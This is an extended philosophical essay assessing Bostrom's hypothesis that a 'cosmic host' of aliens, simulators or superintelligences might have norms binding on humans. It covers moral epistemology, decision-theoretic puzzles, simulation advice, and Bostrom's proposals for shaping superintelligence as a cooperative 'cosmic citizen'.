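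The word "host" suggests hospitality, but Bostrom's definition requires only power. Of the possible hosts, a simulator is most like the owner of a house, since it owns the computer that humans would be living in. But a house guest accepted an invitation and can leave, while simulated people did not choose to come and have nowhere else to go. They are more like children born in the house, and any duties children have to their parents are far smaller than the duties parents have to children they chose to have.

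The immigrant usually chose to come and benefits from the country's roads, courts and police. David Hume questioned in 1748 whether merely staying in a country amounts to consent. He imagined a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the ocean. Humans are in a similar position in the cosmos. They might owe something if the host's norms had kept other civilisations from seizing the Earth, but nobody has evidence that this happened.

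The immigrant analogy works better for the future than for the present. If human spacecraft reached an inhabited region, the travellers would have chosen to go there, the inhabitants could tell them the local rules, and the travellers' actions would affect others. Bostrom recommends that those approaching the host to join it show humility and deference.

Even then, the duty to defer would have limits. A polite guest takes off her shoes when the owner asks, but she does not help him beat his dog. Her duty to defer comes from her own morality, which also gives her grounds to refuse some requests. On the constitutive ground, by contrast, human morality might have no authority to overrule the cosmic host.

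### Whether greater intelligence brings moral knowledge

The epistemic ground depends on there being moral truths independent of what anyone wants or agrees to. Bostrom asks why humans, with their peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better at discovering such truths than a typical member of the host. Members of the host would be far ahead of humans in nearly every other field of knowledge.

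People often defer to experts, but there is no test of moral expertise comparable to checking how many of a surgeon's patients recovered. Although a civilisation's success at building probes shows that it understands physics, we would have to judge its moral record by relying on the human moral opinions whose reliability is in question.

Street's argument makes this problem worse. She argues against realists, who hold that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, even the attitudes people would have after reflection. She argues that natural selection has enormously influenced human values. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and repay favours, as we would expect of creatures whose ancestors reproduced successfully. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that it was sometimes right to kill another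 male's offspring. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might hardly value our individual survival.

A realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, Street says, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Careful reflection cannot correct the problem, because people can only test some of their values against others, and selection has shaped them all.

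The realist may answer that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who believed they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the belief was true. This explanation is simpler, and it also covers tendencies that many people now regard as mistaken, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. She acknowledges that her argument depends on a speculative account of how human values evolved.

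If Street is right about humans, she is probably right about any other species that evolved by natural selection. A civilisation descended from something like lions could reflect for a million years and end up with a sophisticated version of lion ethics. Greater intelligence would help it find moral truths only if it had some way of detecting them. Superintelligent AIs did not evolve by natural selection, but they might have inherited their first values from makers who did, or picked them up by accident in training.

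In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the realist by arguing that the three main objections to a link between moral attitudes and moral facts are all flawed. Other realists say that evolution could have led us to true beliefs without selecting them for their truth. For example, if survival really is good, creatures that evolved to value it hold a true belief. Street would regard this as an astonishingly convenient coincidence. But if one of these replies works, and human values are roughly on course, reflection would tend to improve them, and a host that had reflected for much longer could well know more than we do. The epistemic ground therefore requires both realism and a reply to Street.

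Moral agreement between species with different origins would be useful evidence of moral truth, though the species might agree only because similar pressures shaped them. Selection for survival would act on every inhabited planet, so a shared belief in repaying favours would be weak evidence. A shared belief in helping strangers who can never repay would be harder to explain by selection. Humans have no such evidence yet, because they know of no other civilisation to compare themselves with.

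### Older and wiser?

Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, are more optimistic about aliens. They define "post-persons" as beings who can reason morally and always act on the result, and they think some extraterrestrials are likely to be post-persons. One reason is that the typical Earth-like planet is about 2 billion years older than the Earth, and older civilisations have had longer to become wise. The other is that a civilisation with dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons will destroy itself unless it learns to control its aggression, so the survivors should be better behaved than average.

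Some civilisations may survive by luck. Ćirković and Katić reply that luck averages out to zero over a large number of civilisations. That is true of all civilisations together, but the survivors are luckier than average. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 young civilisations are morally enhanced, and that an enhanced civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving each dangerous technology, while the others have a 10% chance. After one such technology, 90 enhanced civilisations and 990 lucky ones remain, so only 8% of the survivors are enhanced. After two the share is 45%, and after three it is 88%. The filter can therefore leave mostly enhanced civilisations, as Ćirković and Katić want, but only if civilisations face several separate dangers and survive them through moral improvement. The second condition may fail, because a ruthless government that watched everyone closely might prevent nuclear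 war just as well.

Ćirković and Katić explicitly leave open whether post-persons would have superior moral *knowledge*. Beings who always act on their moral reasoning are more conscientious than humans, but their reasoning could start from false premises. Perfectly conscientious lions, for example, would always follow lion ethics, even if those ethics were mistaken.

A host could also have the opposite fault, knowing the moral truth but not caring about it, as a thief may know that stealing is wrong. Bostrom argues for deferring to the host's moral opinions, which may differ from the norms it enforces. *What can we say about the cosmic host* raises the further possibility that some aliens have no moral concepts except those that are useful to them. Such a host could have elaborate norms but no moral opinions to which humans could defer.

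Even a wise and conscientious host could teach humans only through contact. Ćirković and Katić want humans to search for extraterrestrials partly in the hope of receiving moral education from them. Bostrom concedes that, without a message from the host, we may be able to learn its opinions only through our own moral thinking. He still finds it useful to imagine how a question would look to someone with a different culture or evolutionary history, just as people in a quarrel may see it more clearly by imagining a neutral observer's view. This can correct some human biases, but it doesn't give us the host's superior knowledge.

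### Which views of morality can accept which ground

Realists can accept the epistemic ground if they think moral knowledge is possible and that the host is likely to have it. They have to reject the constitutive ground, at least for basic moral truths, because they believe those truths don't depend on anybody's norms. A theological voluntarist can accept the constitutive ground if the host is God, but has no reason to extend it to a civilisation that controls many galaxies.

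Bostrom doubts that the usual division between realists and antirealists is helpful. His account in *Base Camp* allows for moral facts, but Street would class it as antirealist because those facts depend on what communities praise and blame. Someone who holds this account can accept the constitutive ground, provided humans belong to the host's community. The host would also be an authority on its own norms, but only in the way a parliament is an authority on its own laws.

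Street is an antirealist, and thinks that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's attitudes. On this view, an alien's values have no authority over humans. Humans might still want the host's advice, because a superintelligence that had studied us could be much better than we are at working out what we would value after careful thought, even if it didn't share those values.

Nearly everyone who believes in moral reasons can accept the derivative ground, but it applies to humans only weakly until they have some dealings with a host. Someone who believes there are no moral reasons has to reject all three grounds, and would have only prudential reasons for following a host's norms.

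The constitutive and epistemic grounds can't both hold, so someone unsure which view is right shouldn't treat them as independent possibilities. If the host's norms make cruelty wrong, then cruelty wasn't already wrong for the host to discover. Suppose you give realism a 50% chance and Bostrom's account 20%. If realism is true, you think there is a 30% chance that the host's moral opinions would deserve our trust. If Bostrom's account is true, you think there is a 10% chance that the host's norms would apply to humans. The chance that one of the two grounds holds is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 17%, with 15 percentage points coming from the epistemic ground.

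## What the norms might require and how to act without knowing them

Even someone who accepted that the host's norms bind humans could not follow them without some idea of what they require. No host has told us, so people have had to guess. Bostrom offered four guesses in 2022:

1. Avoid harming or disrespecting things around us that the host is likely to care about.
2. Promote cooperation that benefits everyone involved, and help to uphold the cosmic order.
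3. Contribute to the resources of the cosmos, by securing some now and placing them under the control of cosmic norms later.
4. Be modest, peaceable, hard-working and willing to learn, and don't insist too much on getting your own way.

He adds that even very abstract norms might have a short version that anyone could understand, such as "Loving kindness".

People who guess at cosmic norms may only be describing their own morality. One check is to ask whether a guess would still hold for a host with no human sympathies, such as one whose members all want the cosmos to contain as many paper clips as possible. Bostrom's first guess would hold, but only because it is close to a tautology. Any host would want us to spare what it cares about, in this case paper clips. This host would also want us to cooperate, since paper-clip makers gain from reliable partners. It would want us to contribute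 resources too, though it might then turn those resources, including the ones humans live on, into paper clips. And it would want us to be modest, because humble subjects are convenient for any ruler.

The arguments about simulators and large universes don't support the idea that the host's norms require loving kindness, a phrase from human religious traditions. Bostrom says that a future with no concern for the weak would be much bleaker than one with some, which he considers a good reason to favour such concern. This gives us a reason to want the host to be kind, but it isn't evidence that the host is kind.

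### Five principles for a large world

The commentary that set out the assumption ladder proposes five norms, called the "Minimal Large World Set". An agent that follows them keeps an accurate picture of the world, gives some weight to every being whose welfare matters, and prioritizes preventing extreme suffering over creating mild pleasure. It also compromises with distant agents to the extent that its choices correlate with theirs, and it prefers reversible options. The commentary claims that any rational agent facing uncertainty in a large cosmos would have reason to adopt these norms because they would help it achieve its other goals, whatever those are.

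This argument is most convincing for accurate beliefs, which are useful for almost any goal. But agents would want accurate beliefs even if nobody expected it of them, so a norm is hardly necessary. The case for compromise comes directly from evidential cooperation in large worlds and is as strong as that theory. Reversible options suit an agent that expects to learn more about what it should want, but an agent already sure of its goal, such as a paper-clip maker, would do better to make that goal permanent.

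The two norms about welfare are much harder to derive. Evidential cooperation can't supply them, because it leaves out animals and infants. The commentary accepts that the priority of suffering is contested and that some people would drop it. It also proposes the norms only for reflective, cooperative agents with wishes about the whole cosmos, which excludes the members of a host most likely to reject them.

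### Learning from what nobody does

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) tries to infer norms from what old civilisations apparently don't do, rather than from what rational agents would choose. He assumes that such civilisations probably exist or have existed, and that they may have evolved morality too. We see no sign of a Type III civilisation, which uses the energy of an entire galaxy, so he concludes that we probably shouldn't try to become one. We also see no sign that anyone has colonised everything within reach. He argues that old civilisations don't seem to be utilitarians, because utilitarians would have colonised Earth or intervened here to relieve suffering.

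Vallstrom argues that morality evolves to solve problems of cooperation, and that cooperation becomes easier as agents grow richer. He cites a finding that big-game hunters among the Hadza of Tanzania succeeded on average once every 37 hunting days in the wet season. A hunter with a whole carcass gives up little by sharing it, and may survive a bad month because others share with him. Vallstrom thinks the benefits of material resources are often logarithmic. If so, growing from one star to ten is worth as much to a civilisation as growing from 10 billion stars to 100 billion, and the later expansion may not be worth the effort.

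His evidence for logarithmic benefits is mostly about human wellbeing and income. A civilisation that wanted as many paper clips or happy minds as possible would gain as much from its millionth galaxy as from its first.

The empty sky is also weak evidence of a norm, because it would look the same if nobody were there. Suppose you give a 60% chance to there being no old civilisations near enough to see, a 10% chance to there being some that all have a norm against filling galaxies, and a 30% chance to there being some without that norm. Suppose also that an empty-looking sky is certain in the first two cases and has a 20% chance in the third. Seeing one then raises your confidence in the norm only from 10% to 13%, while your confidence that nobody is there rises from 60% to 79%. If you had already assumed that somebody was near enough to see, the same observation would have raised your confidence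 in the norm from 25% to about 63%. So Vallstrom's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that old civilisations exist, and that assumption doesn't place them close to us.

Vallstrom argues that the lack of help on Earth shows that old civilisations aren't utilitarians, but it also seems to count against their having loving kindness. He thinks they would probably help if it took little effort and another old civilisation asked, but would not try to intervene in everything. He adds that we probably wouldn't blame them for failing to help the dinosaurs or the Neanderthals.

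Vallstrom's advice also conflicts with Bostrom's. Securing resources for the cosmic order could mean settling a great many galaxies, which Vallstrom thinks we should probably avoid.

### Whose preferences count

Even if we knew what every member of the host wanted, we would still need to know how the host combined their wishes. Bostrom considers one vote per civilisation, country, person, joule of energy or "int8 operation" (a basic step in some kinds of computing). Older civilisations and those with certain kinds of preferences could have extra votes.

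The choice can matter more than the preferences do. Suppose a host has 100 members, who disagree about what to do with planets where other species live:

| Members | Total population | Total energy | What they want for inhabited planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 young civilisations | 0.9 trillion | 90 units | Leave them alone |
| 9 civilisations of digital minds | 9 trillion | 90 units | Turn them into computers |
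| 1 solitary superintelligence | 1 | 1,000 units | Keep them as museums |

If each civilisation has one vote, the planets are safe, because 90% of them want to leave the planets alone. If each person has one vote, the digital minds win with about 91% of the vote. If votes are weighted by energy, the superintelligence wins with about 85%.

Some voting schemes would be easier to abuse than others. If votes were given per person, digital minds could gain more by copying themselves, and if they were given per civilisation, a civilisation could double its votes by splitting in two. Energy is harder to fake, so civilisations that distrust each other might agree to allot votes by energy, but this would give the most say to those who need protection least. Bostrom's argument doesn't determine which scheme a host would use, so it also leaves open what would happen to the planets.

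### Multiplying the links

If each of the five claims in the full hypothesis has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%.

Each probability has to be conditional on the claims before it. The estimate for shared norms, for example, should be how likely they are *given* that a host exists, cares about distant places and can influence them. Multiplying unconditional probabilities instead can make the total much too low. If two claims each have a 50% chance and are always true or false together, the chance that both are true is 50%, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives 25%.

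The overall probability also depends on how finely we divide the argument. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%, so anyone who splits the five claims further has to raise the probability of each step to keep the same result. A particular guess about the norms may also be wrong, even if humans could in principle discover them. If a guess has a one in four chance of being right, 33% falls to about 8%, and 3% falls to under 1%.

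A low probability doesn't by itself mean we should ignore a norm. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But they know a fire would be bad for them, whereas we don't know how a host would respond to our conduct, and it might punish what we hoped it would reward.

### Hosts with opposite demands

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because they could gain an infinite reward and lose only something finite. The many-gods objection is that a different god might reward people for *not* believing in Pascal's. Unless we know which god is more likely, the argument gives us no reason to choose either.

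The same applies to hosts. Suppose there is a probability p₁ that a host will reward humans for keeping historical records, and a probability p₂ that a host will reward them for destroying records. If either reward is worth R, and keeping records costs c more than destroying them, it is worth keeping them only if:

(p₁ − p₂)R > c

If each host has a 1% chance and R is 1,000 times c, the two rewards cancel and only the cost is left. If the host that wants records has a 1.2% chance instead, the expected gain is twice the cost. Larger rewards reduce the difference in probability needed to cover the cost. If R is a million times c, p₁ has to exceed p₂ by only one in a million, and nobody can estimate the wishes of unknown civilisations that precisely.

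When two opposite demands seem equally likely, the tie is easier to break if there is a general reason to expect one to be more common. For example, a host that wants others to keep agreements can recruit allies who want the same thing, while a host that wants others to break agreements would have trouble making any. This reasoning doesn't help with preserving historical records, because a host that opposes it is as easy to imagine as one that favors it.

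Reversibility can also break a tie. Suppose one possible host wants humans to preserve the simple life on a moon and another wants the moon sterile. If the two hosts are equally likely and have equal stakes, and humans may eventually learn which one is real, it is better to leave the moon alone for now, because humans can still sterilise it later but cannot undo contamination.

If two opposed hosts exist, humans might not have to choose between them. Bostrom suggests that a good cosmic citizen could act as a neutral country sometimes does in a war, by sending humanitarian aid, supporting the laws of war and proposing settlements that benefit both sides. He warns that clumsy meddling can do harm and draw the neutral party into the fight.

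### Muggings and infinities

An unarmed stranger says that he works for the host, which will create a trillion trillion happy lives if you give him $10. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you put the chance that he is telling the truth above one in a trillion trillion, the expected return on your $10 is more than one happy life. If you still refuse, he can promise more. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007.

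We could require the probability to fall at least as fast as the promised reward rises, much as Olum suggested for theories that imply very large universes. We could also cap the value of any outcome, or ignore all probabilities below, say, one in a million. Each of these rules has a drawback. For example, someone who followed the last rule would ignore 10 million separate dangers that each had a one in 10 million chance of killing somebody, even though together they would probably kill someone.

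People sensibly act on 8% chances all the time, so taking a norm seriously because it has an 8% chance of being real is not a Pascal's mugging. The reasoning becomes one when somebody concedes that a norm is almost certainly imaginary but still treats it as important because the cosmos is so large.

An infinite cosmos can have the opposite effect and make everything seem unimportant. If it already contains infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones, saving one person leaves both totals infinite, and subtracting one total from the other gives no definite answer. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis", because a theory that ranks actions by total value then gives no reason to choose one action over another.

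Using averages instead of totals is difficult when the population is infinite. Suppose there are infinitely many planets, each with one happy person and one miserable person. The obvious average is half and half. But we could also sort everyone into sets of two happy people and one miserable person without leaving anyone out, and then two thirds would appear to be happy. We need a measure to decide which way of counting is correct. The natural choice is to count everyone within a sphere and let the sphere grow, but then one person's good deed doesn't change the average.

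Evidential reasoning partly avoids this problem. If one agent in a trillion makes the same choice as you, your choice is evidence about infinitely many agents spread throughout the cosmos, and together they do affect the average. A causal decision theorist cannot use this reply.

Bostrom lists infinities and Pascal's mugging among the questions his 2022 draft leaves for future research. He suggests it can help to ask what a very good person would do, because such a person would choose something even when the calculation gives no answer. However, this method relies on human judgement about who is good, so we can't use it to find where the host's norms differ from ours.

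### Advice for people who may live in a simulation

People have written more practical advice about living under simulators than under any other kind of host. *How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson 2001) argued that any chance of living in a simulation should affect our decisions, because we should weigh all the worlds we might be in. Hanson guessed at simulators' motives from why people run simulations today, and thought that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations would be for entertainment.

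In one of Hanson's examples, somebody in the future simulates a party at the turn of the millennium in order to attend it. The simulation covers one building for one night, and might end early if the guest gets bored. A simulated partygoer who knew this would try to keep everyone entertained, and would see little point in saving for retirement or helping the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation doesn't include Ethiopia. More generally, Hanson advised people to live more for today, care less about others, be entertaining, take part in pivotal events and keep any famous people around them happy.

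The size of these effects depends on how likely you are to be living in a simulation. Suppose you put that chance at 20%, and you have a 95% chance of reaching retirement in an ordinary world but only a 50% chance in a simulation. Your overall chance is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. That is a reason to save slightly less, but not to stop saving.

Hanson considered only what would satisfy ordinary human preferences, so his advice is purely prudential. He recommended being dramatic, which could include being outrageous or violent, but he also recommended being praiseworthy in case the simulators reward good behaviour. His advice to care less about others is nearly the opposite of loving kindness. He doubted that simulators who play God would put much emphasis on humility, since that would seem inconsistent, though he added that morality is often inconsistent.

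Two early readers objected that everything depended on the simulators' motives. Hal Finney made the point generally in an email that Hanson answered. Mark Walker, in another message that Hanson quoted, gave the example of experimenters who want to study people unaware of the simulation. If they shut down any simulation whose inhabitants discover it, we should behave as if we were not in one. Hanson had allowed for this possibility, but thought it might also be a problem if too *few* people suspected they were simulated, because the simulators' own history probably contained many who did.

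Greene (2020), in *The termination risks of simulation science*, takes the danger Walker described more seriously. He argues that a main reason to run ancestor simulations is to find out how history might have gone differently. If the inhabitants discovered they were simulated and this changed their behaviour, the simulation would no longer be useful, and the simulators might end it. Greene therefore thinks we should not run experiments to test whether we live in a simulation. He sees a similar risk in creating ancestor simulations of our own.

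This risk could be serious even if its probability is small. Suppose there is a 30% chance that we live in a simulation, a 1% chance that an experiment would then reveal it, and a 10% chance that the simulators would respond by ending our world. The overall risk is 0.03%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 2.4 million lives, far more than a single physics experiment could justify.

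Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) replies that every civilisation probably wonders at some stage whether it is simulated, including the one the simulators are trying to reproduce. Simulators who ended a simulation whenever this happened could never simulate anything beyond that stage. This is a good reply to fears about discussing the idea, but a weaker one to Greene, who worries about finding proof, because people in the simulators' own past may have run the same experiments and found nothing. Still, the simulators could fake the result, or rewind the simulation and change it, which would probably waste less work than starting again.

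Greene's argument can also be reversed, since some simulators might want to see which civilisations can discover the truth, and might shut down those that never try. If these simulators were as common as Greene's, the risks would cancel out. Greene's simulators are perhaps somewhat more plausible, because researchers on Earth often try to keep their subjects from learning the purpose of a study. That difference may justify skipping an experiment that would teach us little, but hardly giving up an important branch of physics.

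### What a small chance can justify

Bostrom thinks that if cosmic cooperation has "even a small chance" of working, it deserves some effort. His example is rescuing a bumble bee that has flown into your house, which he describes as cooperating with the great unknown. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that such kindness makes distant civilisations kinder to beings like us, and that outcome would be worth a million times the effort, the expected benefit is 1,000 times the effort.

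This calculation would work just as well for a million bees, so it seems to require giving up everything else to rescue insects. Bostrom doesn't think we have to put a value on each bee, multiply it by the number we could save and devote our lives to the result. In 2024 he went further, suggesting that a hard maximising approach might itself be wrong, and that the host might judge how we reached a decision as well as the decision. That protects us from the mugger, but it also means we have to judge how much "some investment" should be without a formula.

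The bee is also a very easy case. Most people would already think it kind to open a window, so the host only has to add a little to a reason they already have. Bostrom's reply is much weaker when following a supposed norm would require a large sacrifice, or when ordinary morality opposes it. Money spent on pleasing a host could have saved people from malaria, and the chance of cosmic cooperation has to justify losing that benefit. The reply also assumes that we know which action counts as cooperating, but helping the bee would not count if the host wanted civilisations to be ruthless.

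Another option is to put off decisions that would use a lot of resources. Bostrom suggests that humanity could keep its resources, and its willingness to use them for moral ends, until it hears from the host or its knowledge comes closer to the host's. He sees two problems with this plan. Later generations might know the norms but not want to follow them, and some of the reasons for following norms may depend on ignorance. For example, a civilisation unsure of its place in the cosmos has a reason to protect the weak, but that reason may disappear if it waits and discovers that it is strong. Humans might therefore do best to commit to protecting the weak now, while leaving open the questions where waiting would not change their motives.

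### What could count as evidence

The guesses that are easiest to accept are also the hardest to test. No discovery could refute the claim that we should spare what the host cares about, because surprising behaviour by aliens would only change our view of what the host cares about. Vallstrom's norm is easier to test. If astronomers found a single civilisation using the energy of an entire galaxy, they would know that not every old civilisation follows the norm, although that civilisation might be breaking a rule the others accept.

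Vallstrom predicts that, other things being equal, people will cooperate more as they become safer and richer. World income per person has risen by about 1,400% since the start of the industrial revolution, and he cites surveys in which many kinds of prejudice have declined. The experiments he cites have mixed results. When one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, people reject unfair offers less often as the sum grows. But when the other player cannot reject the split, people give away a smaller share of a larger sum. All of this evidence is about humans, so it could at most support the mechanism that Vallstrom thinks also works on aliens.

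Mathematical models could show which norms remain stable among agents with many different goals. A norm that survived in almost every model would be a better candidate for a cosmic norm than one that collapsed whenever a few selfish agents joined a group, but we would still not know whether real civilisations resembled the agents in the models. Experiments with language models also offer evidence, though it is very indirect.

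Contact would provide the first direct evidence of the norms, though one civilisation could tell us reliably only about itself, and might lie. Suppose that, before meeting anyone, you consider every possible frequency of a norm among civilisations equally likely. If the first n civilisations you meet all have the norm, the chance that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 67% after one civilisation and 92% after ten. The formula assumes that the civilisations are a random sample and developed the norm independently. Ten neighbours that had traded with each other for a million years might provide little more evidence than one.

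## What the hypothesis implies for building superintelligence

Humans can only guess at cosmic norms, but a superintelligence might guess much better. The practical advice in Bostrom's 2024 draft is therefore mostly about what kind of AI people should build and how soon. He had explored a related idea ten years earlier.

### Following the lead of alien superintelligences

Anyone who builds a superintelligence has to give it a goal that is both safe and possible to program. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gave examples of goals that meet only one of these requirements. Programmers could tell an AI to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but such an AI might turn the Earth into computers. They might be happy with an AI that did what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully, but nobody knew how to write that goal in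 code.

Bostrom suggested a fallback in which the AI would follow the lead of superintelligences it believed existed elsewhere, in the hope that some had values close to ours. He named it after the Hail Mary, the desperate long pass that a losing team throws at the end of an American football game.

In the original version, the AI copies the physical structures it thinks alien superintelligences would build. It will have to settle for similar structures, so programmers would need to define similarity. To us, a large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but by a crude physical measure the cylinder might be more similar.

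In another version, the AI works out how an alien superintelligence would reply if a screen appeared in front of it that described our situation and asked for a program to run. Nobody would actually send a message. The alien might supply a program that served the civilisation asking for help, or one that served the alien's own interests. Bostrom hoped that combining the answers of many aliens would give human interests at least some weight.

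### Cookies and porous values

Bostrom's new proposal in 2014 relied on acausal trade. Programmers would design the AI to value having every other superintelligence make something tiny, such as a particular one-megabyte file. Bostrom calls this tiny thing a cookie. Our AI could not make cookies in places it couldn't reach, but the superintelligences there could make them using very few resources, and in return they would get some influence over what our AI did. He calls this kind of value porous because, like a sponge, it takes up a large volume but leaves plenty of room for other things.

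Suppose programmers try to build a kind AI and accidentally build one that wants as many paper clips as possible. Let U₁ measure its success at making paper clips, and let U₂ be the fraction of alien superintelligences that make a cookie. Leaving out a very small extra term, Bostrom would have the AI maximise:

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

The number γ sets how much the AI cares about cookies. If γ is 0.1 and the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies, it would give up about 0.1% of them, or 100 million galaxies, to persuade 1% of the aliens to make a cookie. (Bostrom puts the figure at a billion, which is ten times what his formula gives.) Humans would still get 100 galaxies even if the aliens obtained only 1% of what the AI would give up, only 1% of them had any human-friendly values, and those values had only 1% of the influence within that group.

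A suitable cookie is hard to choose. A superintelligence has to be able to guess what it is, but a civilisation at our level should not be able to, because our AI would gain nothing by trading with such a civilisation. The guess need not be exact, since a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10²⁴) different files. Bostrom also considered using the human genome as the cookie, so that only AIs from human-like civilisations could trade. But a universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA would also contain AIs looking for almost any other genome, so a superintelligence could make a cookie from a random genome and expect that some AI would trade for it.

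The AI's goal could also give aliens bad incentives. If it counted the fraction of superintelligences that made a cookie, an alien could gain influence by making copies of itself. Bostrom would therefore count only superintelligences that arose independently, but an alien might then try to stop others from arising. And if many civilisations built AIs that wanted cookies, the cookies our AI wanted might already exist, and it would have no reason to offer anything for them. He suggested counting only cookies that somebody made to trade with our AI.

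The figure of 100 galaxies also depends on the assumption that the other 99% of aliens are, on balance, neither for nor against humans. Our AI would trade influence to anyone who made a cookie, so if 1% of the aliens were friendly but 2% were hostile, humans could be worse off with the trade than without it.

Bostrom offered all this as a second-best plan, in case nobody learned in time how to program a better goal. He mentioned that giving aliens some influence might be nice for its own sake, but their main role in the plan was to protect human interests. By 2024, he was asking what humans might owe the aliens.

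### The good cosmic citizen

Bostrom compares the builders of a superintelligence to parents, who have both moral and prudential reasons to raise their children to be good citizens. A good citizen respects the community's norms, cooperates and contributes, but can also pursue her own projects. A good cosmic citizen behaves the same way towards the host as it becomes more powerful and reaches technological maturity. This citizen could be an independent AI or the superintelligent civilisation that humanity might become. Cosmic norms might let it use part of its resources as it liked, which could include looking after humans, though Bostrom doesn't estimate how large that part would be.

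AI researchers usually call an AI aligned if it does what its makers, or humanity, would want. An aligned AI could be a very bad cosmic citizen, for example if humans wanted it to seize every galaxy within reach and ignore any neighbours. Bostrom thinks caring only about the welfare of humans and other beings on Earth could be as objectionable as a person caring only about themselves.

### Why a host might want superintelligence built

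Humans lack the motivation and knowledge to follow cosmic norms, and their obedience wouldn't matter much anyway because they control hardly anything beyond the surface of one planet. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could work out what the norms are, understand the reasons for following them, and have the power to apply them across many galaxies. A host that cared about our region might therefore want us to build one.

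Some of these advantages are more certain than others. A superintelligence would have more power almost by definition. It would probably also have better knowledge, but like humans it couldn't observe places beyond its reach, so it might have to guess whether a host existed. Its motivation to follow the norms is the most doubtful. If the reasons for following them are prudential, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to act on those reasons. But if the reasons are moral, it would also have to care about morality, which greater intelligence doesn't guarantee.

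The host would want a superintelligence here only if it expected our region to be better with one than without. An AI that fully shared the host's aims would be a safe choice, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, though Bostrom notes that this may not be quite as good as never creating it. A cooperative AI with its own aims could be a useful trading partner, but a quarrelsome one might be worse for the host than no superintelligence at all.

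### Whether a host would object to delay

Delaying superintelligence could matter to a host simply because time passes. A century is negligible on astronomical timescales, so the host would lose few resources by waiting. But about 60 million people die each year, and a host that cared about them might want help to reach them sooner. Bostrom also suggests that the number and sophistication of digital minds may be doubling roughly every year. In that case, pausing for a year just before superintelligence could more than double the amount of digital life lived before it arrived, which would be good or bad depending on how those lives went. For a simulator, a delay might save computing power if the simulation ended on a fixed date, or use more if it ended when superintelligence appeared. Bostrom tentatively regards all these effects as fairly unimportant to the host.

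He gives more weight to the chance that a delay means superintelligence is never built. Humans might go extinct first or stagnate permanently. He thinks the current yearly risk of extinction is quite low, but is less sure about permanent stagnation, because a process that will cause it may already have begun. He expects both risks to rise, partly because of AI itself. For example, a government could use AI to censor dissent automatically and catch dissenters with lie detectors, and so impose one set of opinions forever.

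If the risk of permanent failure were 0.5% a year, a six-month pause would lower the chance of ever getting superintelligence by about 0.25%, and a 20-year pause by about 10%. Bostrom gives no such figures. He accepts that a pause could instead raise the chance if racing would lead to a war that destroyed civilisation.

Delay might also change what the superintelligence is like. More time would probably help researchers solve alignment, but an earlier superintelligence might have less spare computing power, so it might improve itself less explosively and be easier to control. It is also unclear whether a host would want alignment solved. Bostrom therefore says he doesn't know whether a host would prefer the character of an earlier or a later superintelligence.

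He concludes that only one consideration about timing seems both important and at least moderately clear: other things being equal, the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that superintelligence never arrives. But this consideration is no clearer than the question about character, because the host would mind if superintelligence never arrived only if it expected a good one.

Suppose a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen is worth 1 to the host, a quarrelsome one is worth −1, and none is worth 0. If there is a 90% chance that humans build a superintelligence, and a 60% chance that it is good if they do, the expected value is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.18. A pause that lowered the first chance to 85% and raised the second to 65% would increase the expected value to about 0.26, so the host would want the pause even though it made it less likely that we would build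 one. If the chance of a good one were only 40%, the expected value without a pause would be −0.18, and the host would prefer that we never built one. Bostrom states the condition that a superintelligence must be better than none when he discusses whether the host wants one, but not when he draws his conclusion about timing.

The argument also depends on the type of host. As Bostrom points out, a simulator could choose whether and when superintelligence appeared in its simulation, unless something prevented it from interfering. The hosts with the most reason to want humans to build it quickly are those that can't affect us causally, and they can influence us only if acausal coordination works.

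### Two six-month pauses

Bostrom thinks the way a pause comes about may matter as much as its length. He compares two pauses of six months:

- **A voluntary pause.** Many developers are racing, and one is about a year ahead. When it works out how to build superintelligence, it waits six months to double-check its safety mechanisms.
- **A global ban.** Shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, campaigners persuade world leaders to forbid anyone to run advanced AI models for six months.

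The voluntary pause is more likely to end on time, because the other developers are catching up. The ban could grow stronger while it lasted, as public opinion hardened and the agencies enforcing it gained staff and influence. Bostrom thinks the ban is therefore more likely to prevent superintelligence permanently.

This is a reasonable guess about how institutions behave, but governments do sometimes let emergency measures lapse, and a ban with a fixed end date and no agency administering it might be easier to lift than he fears. The voluntary pause also requires a developer that has a long lead and is willing to spend half of it on safety. If two developers were only a month apart, neither could wait six months without losing its place, and an agreement binding both might be the only way to get a pause.

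### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Bostrom suggests that a host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how well it cooperates, which depends partly on how many resources it needs to be content. He calls goals resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources can mostly satisfy them, and he thinks human goals are like this. Humans would much rather have the use of one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of using 100, he thinks, because one galaxy would meet most of their needs, even though the expected number of galaxies is the same.

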